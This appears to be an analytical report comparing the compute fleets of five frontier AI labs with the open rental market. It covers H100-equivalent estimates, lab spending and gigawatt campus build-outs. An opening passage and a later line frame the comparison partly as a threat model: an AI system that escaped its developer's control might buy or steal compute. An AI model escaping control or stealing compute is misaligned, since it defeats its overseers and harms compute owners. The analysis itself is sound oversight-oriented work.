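# Frontier AI labs' clusters and the open compute market through 2030

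## What is being compared, and how is it measured?

Companies train AI models and run them for customers on AI chips, which are processors such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU that do enormous numbers of simple calculations at the same time. The capacity of these chips is called "compute". A developer with more compute can run more experiments, train larger models and serve more users. According to estimates in *AI Chip Users* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, the five developers with the most compute in 2025 and 2026 were probably OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (xAI until SpaceX bought it). This report calls these five the frontier labs.

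Comparing one lab's compute with the open market's is useful because different parties have access to each. An AI system that a lab uses as a programmer or researcher runs on the lab's chips and can start further work on them within the limits its supervisors set. Outsiders, such as start-ups and universities, have to buy compute. So would an AI system that had escaped its developer's control, unless it stole the compute. The amount of compute on each side therefore affects where an AI system could do the most, but those amounts depend heavily on what one counts.

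A cluster is a group of chips linked so that thousands of them can work on one job. Clusters sit in data centres, and a campus is a group of neighbouring data-centre buildings with one operator. Most of the world's AI chips belong to the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips.

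Cloud companies rent out chips on several kinds of terms. On-demand customers pay by the hour and can stop at any time, but chips may not be available when they ask. Spot customers get idle chips at a discount, but the company can take them back at short notice. A reserved contract commits the customer to a fixed amount of capacity for months or years, usually at a lower hourly price. Large reserved contracts are often take-or-pay, meaning the customer owes the money whether or not it uses the chips. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives five years as a typical length, citing the industry research firm SemiAnalysis.

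### Who has the use of a chip

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs that matter most, own almost none of the chips they use, so dividing lab from market by chip ownership would misclassify their compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a register of who holds the world's AI chips, credits rented compute to the cloud company that provides it. That is correct for a register of owners, but it lists OpenAI's capacity under Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so using the register to compare labs would make OpenAI appear to have almost no compute.

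OpenAI rents by choice. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by its chief financial officer (Friar, 2026), described "partnering rather than owning" as a way to keep the balance sheet light. Anthropic's accounts look similar. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reported from the company's prospectus that it spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and by the end of June had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

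Anthropic has since begun a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and run the sites, and Anthropic leases the compute. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, described this as "essentially standing up its own data centers", but Anthropic is still renting. The lessor may be a company that exists only to hold the chips. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a financing vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, $29 billion of it guaranteed by the chip designer Broadcom. Measured by ownership, that vehicle is one of the larger holders of compute in the world, although it trains no models.

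Ownership can also overstate how much computing capacity a lab has. Google has more AI chips than any other company, but it rents many of them to outsiders and uses others for search and advertising. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's share was between a third and two-thirds of the Google chips in operation at the end of 2025. SpaceX owns Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and in May 2026 agreed to rent all of it to Anthropic. Those chips now add to Anthropic's capacity and are no longer available to SpaceXAI.

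A lab fleet is all the compute available to a lab, by contract or by allocation from its parent company, for research, training and serving customers. A reserved chip that sits idle overnight is still part of the fleet, since nobody else can rent it and Epoch AI does not try to model how busy the chips are.

Some chips are hard to assign to a lab. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models running on its own chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft do the same with Anthropic's. Following the labs' own accounting, Epoch AI counts this compute for Anthropic, which pays for it, and tries to exclude it for OpenAI, which does not. The choice may change either lab's total by 10 to 25%. Control seems a better test than payment for estimating how much compute an AI system inside a lab could use. A lab may be unable to move chips in a partner's cloud from serving customers to research, so Anthropic's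 figure is probably a little too high. For DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, nobody outside Google or Meta can say exactly which compute belongs to frontier AI and which to the advertising business.

The boundary of research compute, the part of a fleet used for experiments and training, is even less clear. Anthropic told investors that it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and it does not disclose how it decides the split. A lab that wanted more research compute could use capacity that now serves its customers.

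### Three sizes of market

The compute outside a lab can be measured in more than one way. The widest measure is all operational AI compute outside that lab's fleet. Sales overstate operational compute because chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, before the chips are installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s. If chips take three months to go into service, about 16 million of those were running. If they take six months, about 12 million were, a quarter fewer.

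Much of the rest of the world's compute, including the chips that run Instagram's recommendations and those of rival labs, is not for sale at any price an ordinary buyer could offer. The rented pool is narrower and covers only the compute that cloud companies rent to customers, including what is already under contract. No company publishes a figure for this pool alone. Google's finance chief put about half of the company's machine-learning compute in its cloud division in 2025, but that half also serves Google's Gemini models to business customers, who are renting a model rather than a chip.

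The rented pool also includes chips that the labs rent. OpenAI rents its chips from cloud companies, so anyone who divides OpenAI's fleet by the rented pool has to subtract OpenAI's contracts from the pool first, or the same chips will count in both the numerator and the denominator. DeepMind mostly runs on chips that its parent owns, so there is little or nothing to subtract.

The narrowest measure is the uncommitted pool, the compute that a new customer could rent within weeks. It is a small part of the rented pool, since long-term contracts already cover much of the cloud market. Labs also rent from the uncommitted pool. When demand for Claude, Anthropic's model, exceeds the capacity Anthropic has reserved, the company buys short-term compute at a higher price per unit, which leaves less for everyone else.

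The right measure depends on the buyer. A newcomer who needs compute soon is limited to the uncommitted pool. A company with money and a year to wait can bid for the rented pool as contracts expire, or pay a current customer to give up its place. The rest of the world's compute is the right measure for total capacity and for theft, since a thief can also take chips that aren't on the market.

### Gigawatts and H100-equivalents

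Companies announce data centres in units of electrical power, and those announcements are the best evidence about most labs. One gigawatt (GW) is somewhat more than the city of San Diego draws on average. IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, meaning chips, the servers that hold them, and networking. Facility power adds cooling and other overhead. The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power, which is 30% more. Where Epoch has no better evidence about a site, it estimates facility power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for hyperscalers and by 1.4 for others. IT power and facility power are both capacities, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity.

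Power is a poor guide to computing, because newer chips do more with each watt. The other unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), corrects for this by expressing a group of chips as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. In Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre estimates, the calculation is:

H100e = number of chips × 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵

A chip's H100 equivalents (H100e) are its speed divided by the H100's. Nvidia's data sheet lists an H100 speed that assumes the chip can skip multiplications by zero, and Epoch AI halves that figure because most training does not skip them. Google's seventh-generation TPU performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

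H100e is based on the top speed on the data sheet, which real workloads do not reach, and it leaves out memory and the links between chips. It also assumes eight-bit arithmetic, which suits training better than serving customers, where developers often use less precise numbers. Still, a fleet's H100e figure is a much better guide than its power to how much work it can do.

### From one unit to the other

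OpenAI is the only frontier lab to have disclosed several years of capacity figures. Its CFO, Sarah Friar, gave 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025. To convert the 2025 figure into H100 equivalents (H100e), Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled the mix Nvidia was selling at the time, allowing about three months for installation. It divides the power among the chip types, calculates how many of each that power could run, and adds up their speeds. It estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

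Friar did not state whether she meant IT power or facility power. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance to IT power, partly because facility power would imply that OpenAI had just over 1 million H100e, which is surprisingly low. An estimate based on spending, which shares few assumptions with the power-based one, lends some support to IT power. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, enough at the prices of the time to rent about 1.64 million H100e by the end of the year.

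Dividing 1.74 million by 1.9 gives 0.92 million H100e per gigawatt. In *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, Epoch AI profiles a campus that OpenAI will use later and projects 5.1 million H100e there on 1.75 GW of IT power in the last quarter of 2028, or 2.9 million per gigawatt. The site is part of OpenAI's Stargate programme of American campuses, and Oracle will own the chips. The table compares both ratios with those of single chip types, using Epoch AI's figures for power and speed.

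| Hardware | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | H100e per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 0.69 million |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about 871 W | 0.66 | 0.75 million |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 1.21 million |
| OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 (estimate) | mixed | mixed | 0.92 million |
| Stargate New Mexico, end of 2028 (projection) | not yet installed | not yet installed | 2.9 million |

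OpenAI's figure falls between those of the H100 and the GB200, as expected for a fleet made up largely of those two generations. The New Mexico figure is less reliable because the site had no working chips at the end of July 2026, and the projection depends on how efficient the chips of 2028 turn out to be.

Confusing IT power with facility power can invalidate a comparison between campuses. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, a survey of the programme's sites, lists a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with 4.2 million H100e on 2 GW, or 2.1 million per gigawatt. That makes it look much less efficient than the New Mexico campus when the latter is measured by IT power. But New Mexico is to have up to 2.45 GW of on-site generating capacity, exactly 1.4 times its IT power, and its 5.1 million H100e divided by 2.45 GW is also 2.1 million per gigawatt. The 2 GW listed for Texas is therefore almost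 certainly facility power.

Because chips keep improving, a fleet grows faster in H100e than in gigawatts. OpenAI's power grew 9.5-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while its compute grew about 17-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If a lab's chips are newer than everyone else's, its size relative to the market can also grow faster in H100e than in gigawatts. Suppose a lab has 1.9 GW and the market has 10 GW, both with OpenAI's 2025 mix of chips. The lab then adds a campus like the one in New Mexico, and the market adds nothing. The ratio of the lab to the market rises from 0.19 to 0.37 in gigawatts, but from 0.19 to 0.75 in H100e. If the market had also bought the new chips in proportion to its size, the ratio would have stayed at 0.19 in both units. A claim that a lab is pulling away from the market therefore needs a unit and some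 evidence about who is getting the newest chips.

### Share and ratio

The comparison also depends on whether the lab's own fleet is counted in the denominator. A lab's share is its fleet divided by the world total, which includes the fleet, while the lab-to-market ratio divides the fleet by a measure of the market that excludes it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e out of an estimated 16 million running worldwide, a share of 11%. The rest of the world had 14.3 million, so the ratio was 0.12, or about one to eight.

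At that size the share and the ratio are nearly the same, so confusing them matters little. They diverge as a lab grows, because a share can't exceed 100% but a ratio has no upper limit. A lab with half the world's compute has a ratio of 1, and a lab with 80% has a ratio of 4. Growth from the first to the second could be reported as a 30-percentage-point rise in share or as a quadrupling of the lab's advantage.

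## How much compute does one frontier lab have today?

OpenAI probably had the largest fleet of the five frontier labs at the end of 2025, with about 1.74 million H100e. Google DeepMind had about 1.58 million, and the figures are uncertain enough that it may have been ahead. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates in millions of H100e, and rougher ones for a year earlier. The end of 2025 is the latest date for which Epoch AI has estimated all five fleets.

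| Lab | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | OpenAI's own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
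| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Chip counts at two campuses |

Epoch AI gives every uncertain input a range of plausible values, draws from those ranges many times and calculates the fleet for each draw. Its interval contains nine in ten of the results. Some of the input ranges are guesses, which makes the intervals less reliable, but their widths still show where the evidence is thin. The top of the interval is 1.3 times the bottom for SpaceXAI, 1.7 times for OpenAI, 2.0 for Anthropic, 2.5 for DeepMind and 2.7 for Meta.

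### Where the estimates come from

SpaceXAI's figure is the most reliable because it is nearly a count of chips. Almost all of the lab's compute was at two campuses near Memphis, and SpaceX, now a listed company, has published a good deal about both. They held about 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and smaller sites and rented capacity added perhaps 60,000. The main doubt is whether a second batch of 110,000 chips at the newer campus was running by then. Epoch AI's satellite-based model suggests it was not. Epoch's median for the total is 635,000 in its documentation and 615,000 in its announcement, a difference too small to matter.

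OpenAI's figure is based on the power capacity it disclosed, and an estimate from its cloud spending is nearly the same. Nvidia's annual report also mentions "one AI research and deployment company", the words OpenAI uses to describe itself, whose cloud purchases brought in a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue. This suggests that OpenAI's fleet is very large but doesn't help narrow down its size.

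Anthropic has not disclosed its capacity, so Epoch AI starts from a 1.4 GW estimate that OpenAI gave its investors in a memo. Because OpenAI was estimating from outside and had a reason to make a competitor look small, Epoch AI allows for anything from 1.0 to 1.9 GW. How much computing that power supports depends on the chips. Anthropic rents Nvidia chips, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and the Trainium2 does less computing per watt than the others. If Trainium2 chips use about half the power, each megawatt supports about 865 H100e, and 1.4 GW comes to 1.19 million H100e. The exact mix matters little, since raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

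A campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and an Amazon campus in Mississippi that Anthropic probably also uses held about 200,000. Anthropic rents many more chips elsewhere, so a total above 1 million is plausible.

Anthropic's spending is harder to reconcile with that total. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, yet supposedly had 74% as much power. Part of the gap arises because Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper to rent than Nvidia's. Growth late in the year may explain more of it. Anthropic has since published accounts showing compute and infrastructure expenses of $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025. If the $6.8 billion figure is right, it spent nearly twice as much in the second half, and its fleet in December was much larger than its average for the year.

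Outsiders know roughly how many chips Google and Meta own, but very little about how many go to DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI assumes that 3.4 million were running. Epoch AI assigns DeepMind 35% of the half that Google allots to its cloud division, for serving Gemini to businesses, and 57% of the other half, for research and consumer products. DeepMind's estimated total is 46% of Google's running compute, or 1.58 million H100e.

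Both percentages are informed guesses. Gemini's business customers probably used less than 1 million H100e, because Anthropic probably sold more AI to businesses than Google did and served all its customers with less than that. For the internal half, the main clue is that Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 under an accounting heading that mostly covers shared AI research. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development that year, but Google gets its compute more cheaply, so DeepMind may have used about 1 million H100e for research alone. However, search, advertising and self-driving cars compete for the same chips.

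Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, of which perhaps 1.7 million were running. Analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 estimated that 50 to 60% of Meta's chips ran recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the compute Meta added that year to the lab. Epoch AI's median estimate from these figures is that the lab has about half of Meta's compute, with a range from a third to 80%, and it calls the result "pretty rough". Capacity rented from cloud companies adds about 90,000 H100e.

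Better counts of Google's or Meta's chips would therefore do little to narrow the intervals. Only the companies could narrow them much, by disclosing how they divide their compute.

### How fast the fleets have grown

OpenAI's growth is the best documented. Its disclosed power roughly tripled each year, and its computing capacity roughly quadrupled, from about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to about 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that a lab with 1 million H100e could run dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once.

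The early figures are imprecise. OpenAI appears to have rounded its power to the nearest 0.1 GW, so its 0.2 GW for 2023 could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, and growth in 2024 could be anything from 2.2-fold to 4.3-fold. The estimate of the 2024 fleet also depends on the method. When Epoch AI uses OpenAI's cloud spending instead of its power, the median is 506,000 H100e, and the fleet grew 3.2-fold in 2025 rather than 4.5-fold. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its capacity at each year-end, while a year's spending has to be converted into a rate for its last day. The evidence supports growth of about fourfold a year, but not a more precise figure.

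Anthropic grew faster, increasing 5.7-fold from about 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.19 million a year later. The 2024 figure is estimated from spending and the 2025 figure from power, so the change of method may exaggerate the growth. The median estimates for DeepMind and Meta roughly quadrupled in 2025, and SpaceXAI's tripled. The 2024 figures for DeepMind and Meta assume even wider ranges for the labs' shares, so their growth rates are very rough.

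### Spending in 2026

The best evidence for 2026 is financial, because Anthropic had to publish its accounts when it filed for a stock-market listing in October. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), an amendment in November reported $9.9 billion for the third quarter, which is more than in the first half.

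Anthropic's quarterly compute spending has risen steeply. Tom's Hardware reported that the company earned $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute in the second quarter, and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives that quarter's revenue as $11.56 billion. These figures imply second-quarter compute spending of about $5.6 billion, which leaves about $3.4 billion for the first. Compute expenses then rose by nearly 80% in the third quarter, while revenue rose by 47%. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company returned to an operating loss, which Anthropic blamed mainly on the $5 billion it had spent on more expensive short-term compute.

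Over a longer period, Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Its spending grew 5.8-fold in 2024, 2.7-fold in 2025 and 4.8-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would reach $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic spent as much in 2025 as OpenAI did in 2024, so by this measure it was about a year behind. It has narrowed the gap since, but the $18.8 billion it spent in the first nine months of 2026 is still well short of OpenAI's pace.

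A lab's compute usually grows faster than its spending because each dollar buys more computing every year. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' computing per dollar has historically improved by about 30% a year. At that rate, a lab that triples its spending in a year gets about 3.9 times as much compute, and one that quadruples it gets about 5.2 times as much.

New chips also push down the rents on old ones. An H100 cost about $3 an hour on a one-year contract in 2023 and a little over $2 through 2024. By August 2025, customers who signed for three years paid about $1.30 for an H100 and $3.30 for a GB200, which is 2.53 times as fast. Per H100e the two prices were the same, as one would expect if customers mostly care about computing and can choose either chip. (Part of the fall since 2024 reflects the longer contract.)

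In 2026 this stopped working for anyone who needed chips quickly. By May, hourly rental prices had risen about 30% that year. Short-term compute made up about half of Anthropic's third-quarter bill, so its fleet almost certainly grew more slowly than its spending that quarter.

### Fleets in late 2026

Epoch AI has no formal estimate for the end of 2026, but it has cited third-party forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW by then. If these forecasts refer to IT power and OpenAI adds chips about as efficient as the GB200, its fleet would be between 5.5 million and 6.7 million H100e at the end of the year. If its fleet instead grew fourfold for another year, it would reach a similar size, 7 million H100e.

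OpenAI's budget is consistent with a fleet of that size. At $1.50 per H100e-hour, $50 billion pays for an average of 3.8 million H100e over the year, which is also the average of a fleet that grows at a constant percentage rate from 1.74 million to 7 million. This is only a consistency check, since the $50 billion is planned spending and the price is an assumption.

Anthropic's accounts suggest a smaller fleet than the forecasts do. The company's third-quarter bill consists of about $4.9 billion for long-term compute and $5 billion for short-term compute. Long-term compute probably cost $1.20 to $1.50 per H100e-hour, the range Epoch AI uses for large contracts in 2025. Anthropic's first-quarter bill implies roughly the same price if its fleet was 1.19 million H100e. The price of short-term compute is harder to guess. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 280,000 H100e,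 or about $4.50 per H100e-hour, and Anthropic may have paid a similar price.

At those prices, long-term spending bought 1.5 million to 1.9 million H100e and short-term spending about 0.5 million, for a total of 2.0 million to 2.4 million. If short-term compute cost only $2.50 an hour, the total would be as high as 2.8 million. Anthropic's known additions are consistent with this range. By the middle of the year it had taken over about 280,000 H100e from SpaceX, and the Indiana campus had grown by about 200,000, which would bring the fleet to at least 1.67 million if nothing else had changed.

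A fleet of 2.0 million to 2.8 million H100e is about twice what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. This is an average for July to September, when the fleet was growing quickly. To reach 5 GW by December, Anthropic would still have to roughly double its compute again within a few months. That is possible, since its rent to SpaceX alone is due to rise to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, expected in December. But the forecasts for Anthropic look high, and 3 million to 4 million H100e at the end of 2026 seems a better guess.

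Anthropic has committed to spend $70 billion over the next 12 months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That is nearly twice its third-quarter spending rate. OpenAI has forecast internally that it will have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts of compute in 2027.

SpaceXAI's fleet could shrink even as SpaceX builds more capacity. Epoch AI estimated the fleet at about 1.1 million H100e in mid-2026, after the first lease to Anthropic but before the lease to Google began in October.

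### How much of a fleet goes to research

In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the other half to serve its roughly one billion users. Its research compute was therefore around 900,000 H100e at the end of the year. The research share was higher in 2024, when most research compute went to experiments rather than the final training runs of released models.

Most of Anthropic's compute spending goes to training, research and its own use of Claude. According to Tom's Hardware, serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion in the first half of 2026, or 27% of the compute bill. Free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for the other uses. The same calculation gives 52% for the first half of 2025. Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold between the two periods, but its cost of serving customers rose only 2.3-fold.

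This reading assumes, among other things, that all compute not used by paying customers or free users counts as research. The remainder includes the compute that runs Claude for Anthropic's own staff, which may be large, since Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. The 66% therefore includes AI agents that write code inside Anthropic, although they run a finished model and train nothing. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that paying customers get about 25% of Anthropic's compute and that research and training get the rest. That split has no separate category for free users or internal use.

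The reading also assumes that a share of spending equals the same share of compute. If Anthropic serves customers on expensive chips rented short-term and does research on cheap Trainium chips, research would get more than 66% of the H100e, and the reverse would give it less. Finally, the split depends on Anthropic's undisclosed method of dividing the cost of its shared chips. Assigning more of that cost to research makes serving customers look more profitable, so a company about to sell shares has some incentive to assign more there, within what its auditors accept. Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public should be able to track how labs allocate compute.

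The two labs' figures are not quite comparable, because only Anthropic's total includes the compute that cloud partners use to sell its models. Correcting for this widens the difference between the figures. Epoch AI's high estimate is that Microsoft uses compute equal to 25% of OpenAI's fleet to sell OpenAI's models. Counting that much would lower OpenAI's research share from 50% to 40%.

Anthropic also kept most of its compute for research and internal use while, by its own account, it could not meet its customers' demand. If the first-half split held in the third quarter, 1.3 million to 1.9 million H100e went to research, training and internal use, compared with about 1.74 million in OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

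## How big are the gigawatt campuses, and when will they be finished?

The frontier labs are putting much of their new compute into a few very large campuses. The table covers nine of them and mostly uses Epoch AI's estimates. The figures for current IT power are from November 2026, except Fairwater Wisconsin's, which Epoch AI last updated in July.

| Campus | IT power now (MW) | Planned IT power (MW) | Planned completion | Planned compute (million H100e) | Chip owner | Users |
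|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | about 350 | about 350 | complete | 0.3 | SpaceX | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,531 | early 2027 | 1.8 | SpaceX | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 1,925 | March 2028 | 1.7 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 824 | probably complete | 1.0 | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 676 | 1,022 | Q3 2028 | 1.2 | Meta | Meta |
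| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 369 | 2,263 | Q2 2028 | 4.5 | Microsoft | Microsoft and probably OpenAI |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 0 | 1,632 | January 2028 | 4.1 | Meta | Meta |
| Stargate Shackelford County, Texas | 0 | about 1,400 | Q4 2028 | 4.2 | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Stargate New Mexico | 0 | 1,750 | Q4 2028 | 5.1 | Oracle | OpenAI |

Together the nine campuses have about 4.5 GW of IT power now and 12.7 GW planned. Their compute is due to grow faster, from 4.8 million H100e to about 24 million, because the later sites will use newer chips. That would exceed the combined compute of all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Three-quarters of the planned compute is due at Hyperion, Fairwater Wisconsin and the two unfinished Stargate campuses. Of these four, only Fairwater has any chips running.

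One lab doesn't always use all of a campus's capacity. Three companies use Colossus 2, including Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, and nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI knows how they divide Fairwater. The planned totals leave out company targets that Epoch AI can't confirm. Meta says Hyperion will reach 5 GW, but Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* found no concrete evidence that the Louisiana site alone will.

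Epoch AI published two estimates of Colossus 2's power capacity in November. Its chart *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated 6 November, gives the campus 946 MW and ranks it behind New Carlisle. Its overview from late November gives 1,246 MW and ranks the campus first. Both are estimates of IT power. A switch from IT power to facility power would have left the estimate of computing capacity unchanged, but that estimate also rose by about a third, from 1.11 million to 1.475 million H100e.

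The lower figure dates from June. Epoch AI's research index, *AI data centers*, summarises a report of 6 November that put a Huawei campus at 7% of Colossus 2's compute. That percentage is right only if Colossus 2 had 1.11 million H100e. Epoch AI must have raised its estimate after that, probably in the database update of 23 November. The extra 300 MW is about half the growth Epoch AI had expected by February 2027.

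The June figure was based on chip counts in SpaceX's stock-market filing. The newer figure looks less certain, since 300 MW would power about 144,000 chips, which matches none of the batches SpaceX has announced. *SpaceX*, Heffernan's article for investors, quotes a September post in which Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, listed 550,000 chips at Colossus 2 and promised 440,000 more by the end of November. All 990,000 chips would need about 2.1 GW. Some may be going into a neighbouring building, and some installed chips may not have power yet.

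### Measuring a campus from outside

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the size of a campus's cooling plant is a good guide to its power. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans in satellite images and estimates what each unit can remove, using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

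The overhead exists because the plant also has to remove heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling capacity. The water flow listed in a permit for the site implies almost exactly the same capacity.

When the number and type of chips are known, Epoch AI prefers a different calculation:

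IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The server power includes a chip's share of the processors and memory around it, and the factor of 1.14 covers the remaining IT equipment. The table's figure for Colossus 1 uses this method. Musk posted that the site had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s (an H100 with more memory) and 30,000 GB200s, which comes to about 350 MW. Those chips are equivalent to about 276,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's figure of 280,000.

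The chips at most campuses are unknown, so Epoch AI guesses their types from what the owner was buying at the time, then converts estimated power into compute much as it does for OpenAI's fleet. Errors in either the power estimate or the chip guess carry over into the compute estimate.

Permits are most useful for learning what owners plan to build. Data centres have backup diesel generators, which pollute, so their owners usually need air-quality permits that list the generators and their size. Opening dates are rougher estimates. Epoch AI generally assumes that a building starts operating about five months after its roof is complete, or later if the cooling or power equipment isn't there yet.

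Combining several sources can narrow the range of power estimates. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power, from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. An estimate from one source can be badly wrong. When Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at Fairwater Wisconsin for cooling towers, its model gave 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The cooling method doesn't work for New Carlisle, one of the world's two largest campuses, because Amazon cools the chips with outside air and there are no large cooling units to count. The estimate for that campus comes from filings, chip data and the state of the buildings.

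Epoch AI says its estimates of a site's IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For New Carlisle, that range is roughly 740 to 1,450 MW, so the order of the top two sites is uncertain. The factor of 1.4 is a safer guide than the smaller errors in cases with a known answer, where the cooling model's results were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. Epoch AI adjusted the model using those same cases.

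Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the missing capacity is probably in smaller data centres, since Epoch AI looks for the largest ones first.

### Past projections against what happened

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) named five campuses that would probably pass 1 GW of facility power in 2026. To test that list, the table converts later IT figures to facility power with Epoch AI's usual multipliers, 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for SpaceX. It also uses Epoch AI's estimate of 147 MW per building at Abilene.

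| Campus | Forecast date for 1 GW | Estimated date reached | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | not by late November | at least 8 months |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | not by late November | at least 6 months |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 | 4 months |

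All five campuses were late. The Atlanta site, then listed as Fayetteville, which Epoch AI had called a borderline case, now has 636 MW of IT power, and Prometheus has 676 MW. Neither reaches 1 GW of facility power, even when the higher multiplier is used to convert from IT power. The forecasts would look worse if they were read as IT power, because New Carlisle didn't pass 1 GW of IT power until October.

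Some of these dates are uncertain. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reports that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings by 10 September but had given no date for the other two. Epoch AI assumes they opened on 1 November, based on how long earlier buildings took. If they haven't opened, Abilene is still below 1 GW.

Epoch AI's forecast of size was more accurate for Colossus 2. It expected the site to have 1.4 million H100e in 2026, and the estimate for late November is 1.475 million. But Epoch AI lowered its estimate for Prometheus. In June, it listed Prometheus as the largest site in the world, with 760,000 H100e. By October, Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* gave a figure of only 536,000, so New Carlisle, with 686,000, was probably larger all along.

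Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin campus is now expected to be smaller and to take longer than projected in 2025. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW by late 2027. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now projects 2,263 MW of IT power, or about 2.7 GW of facility power, in the second quarter of 2028.

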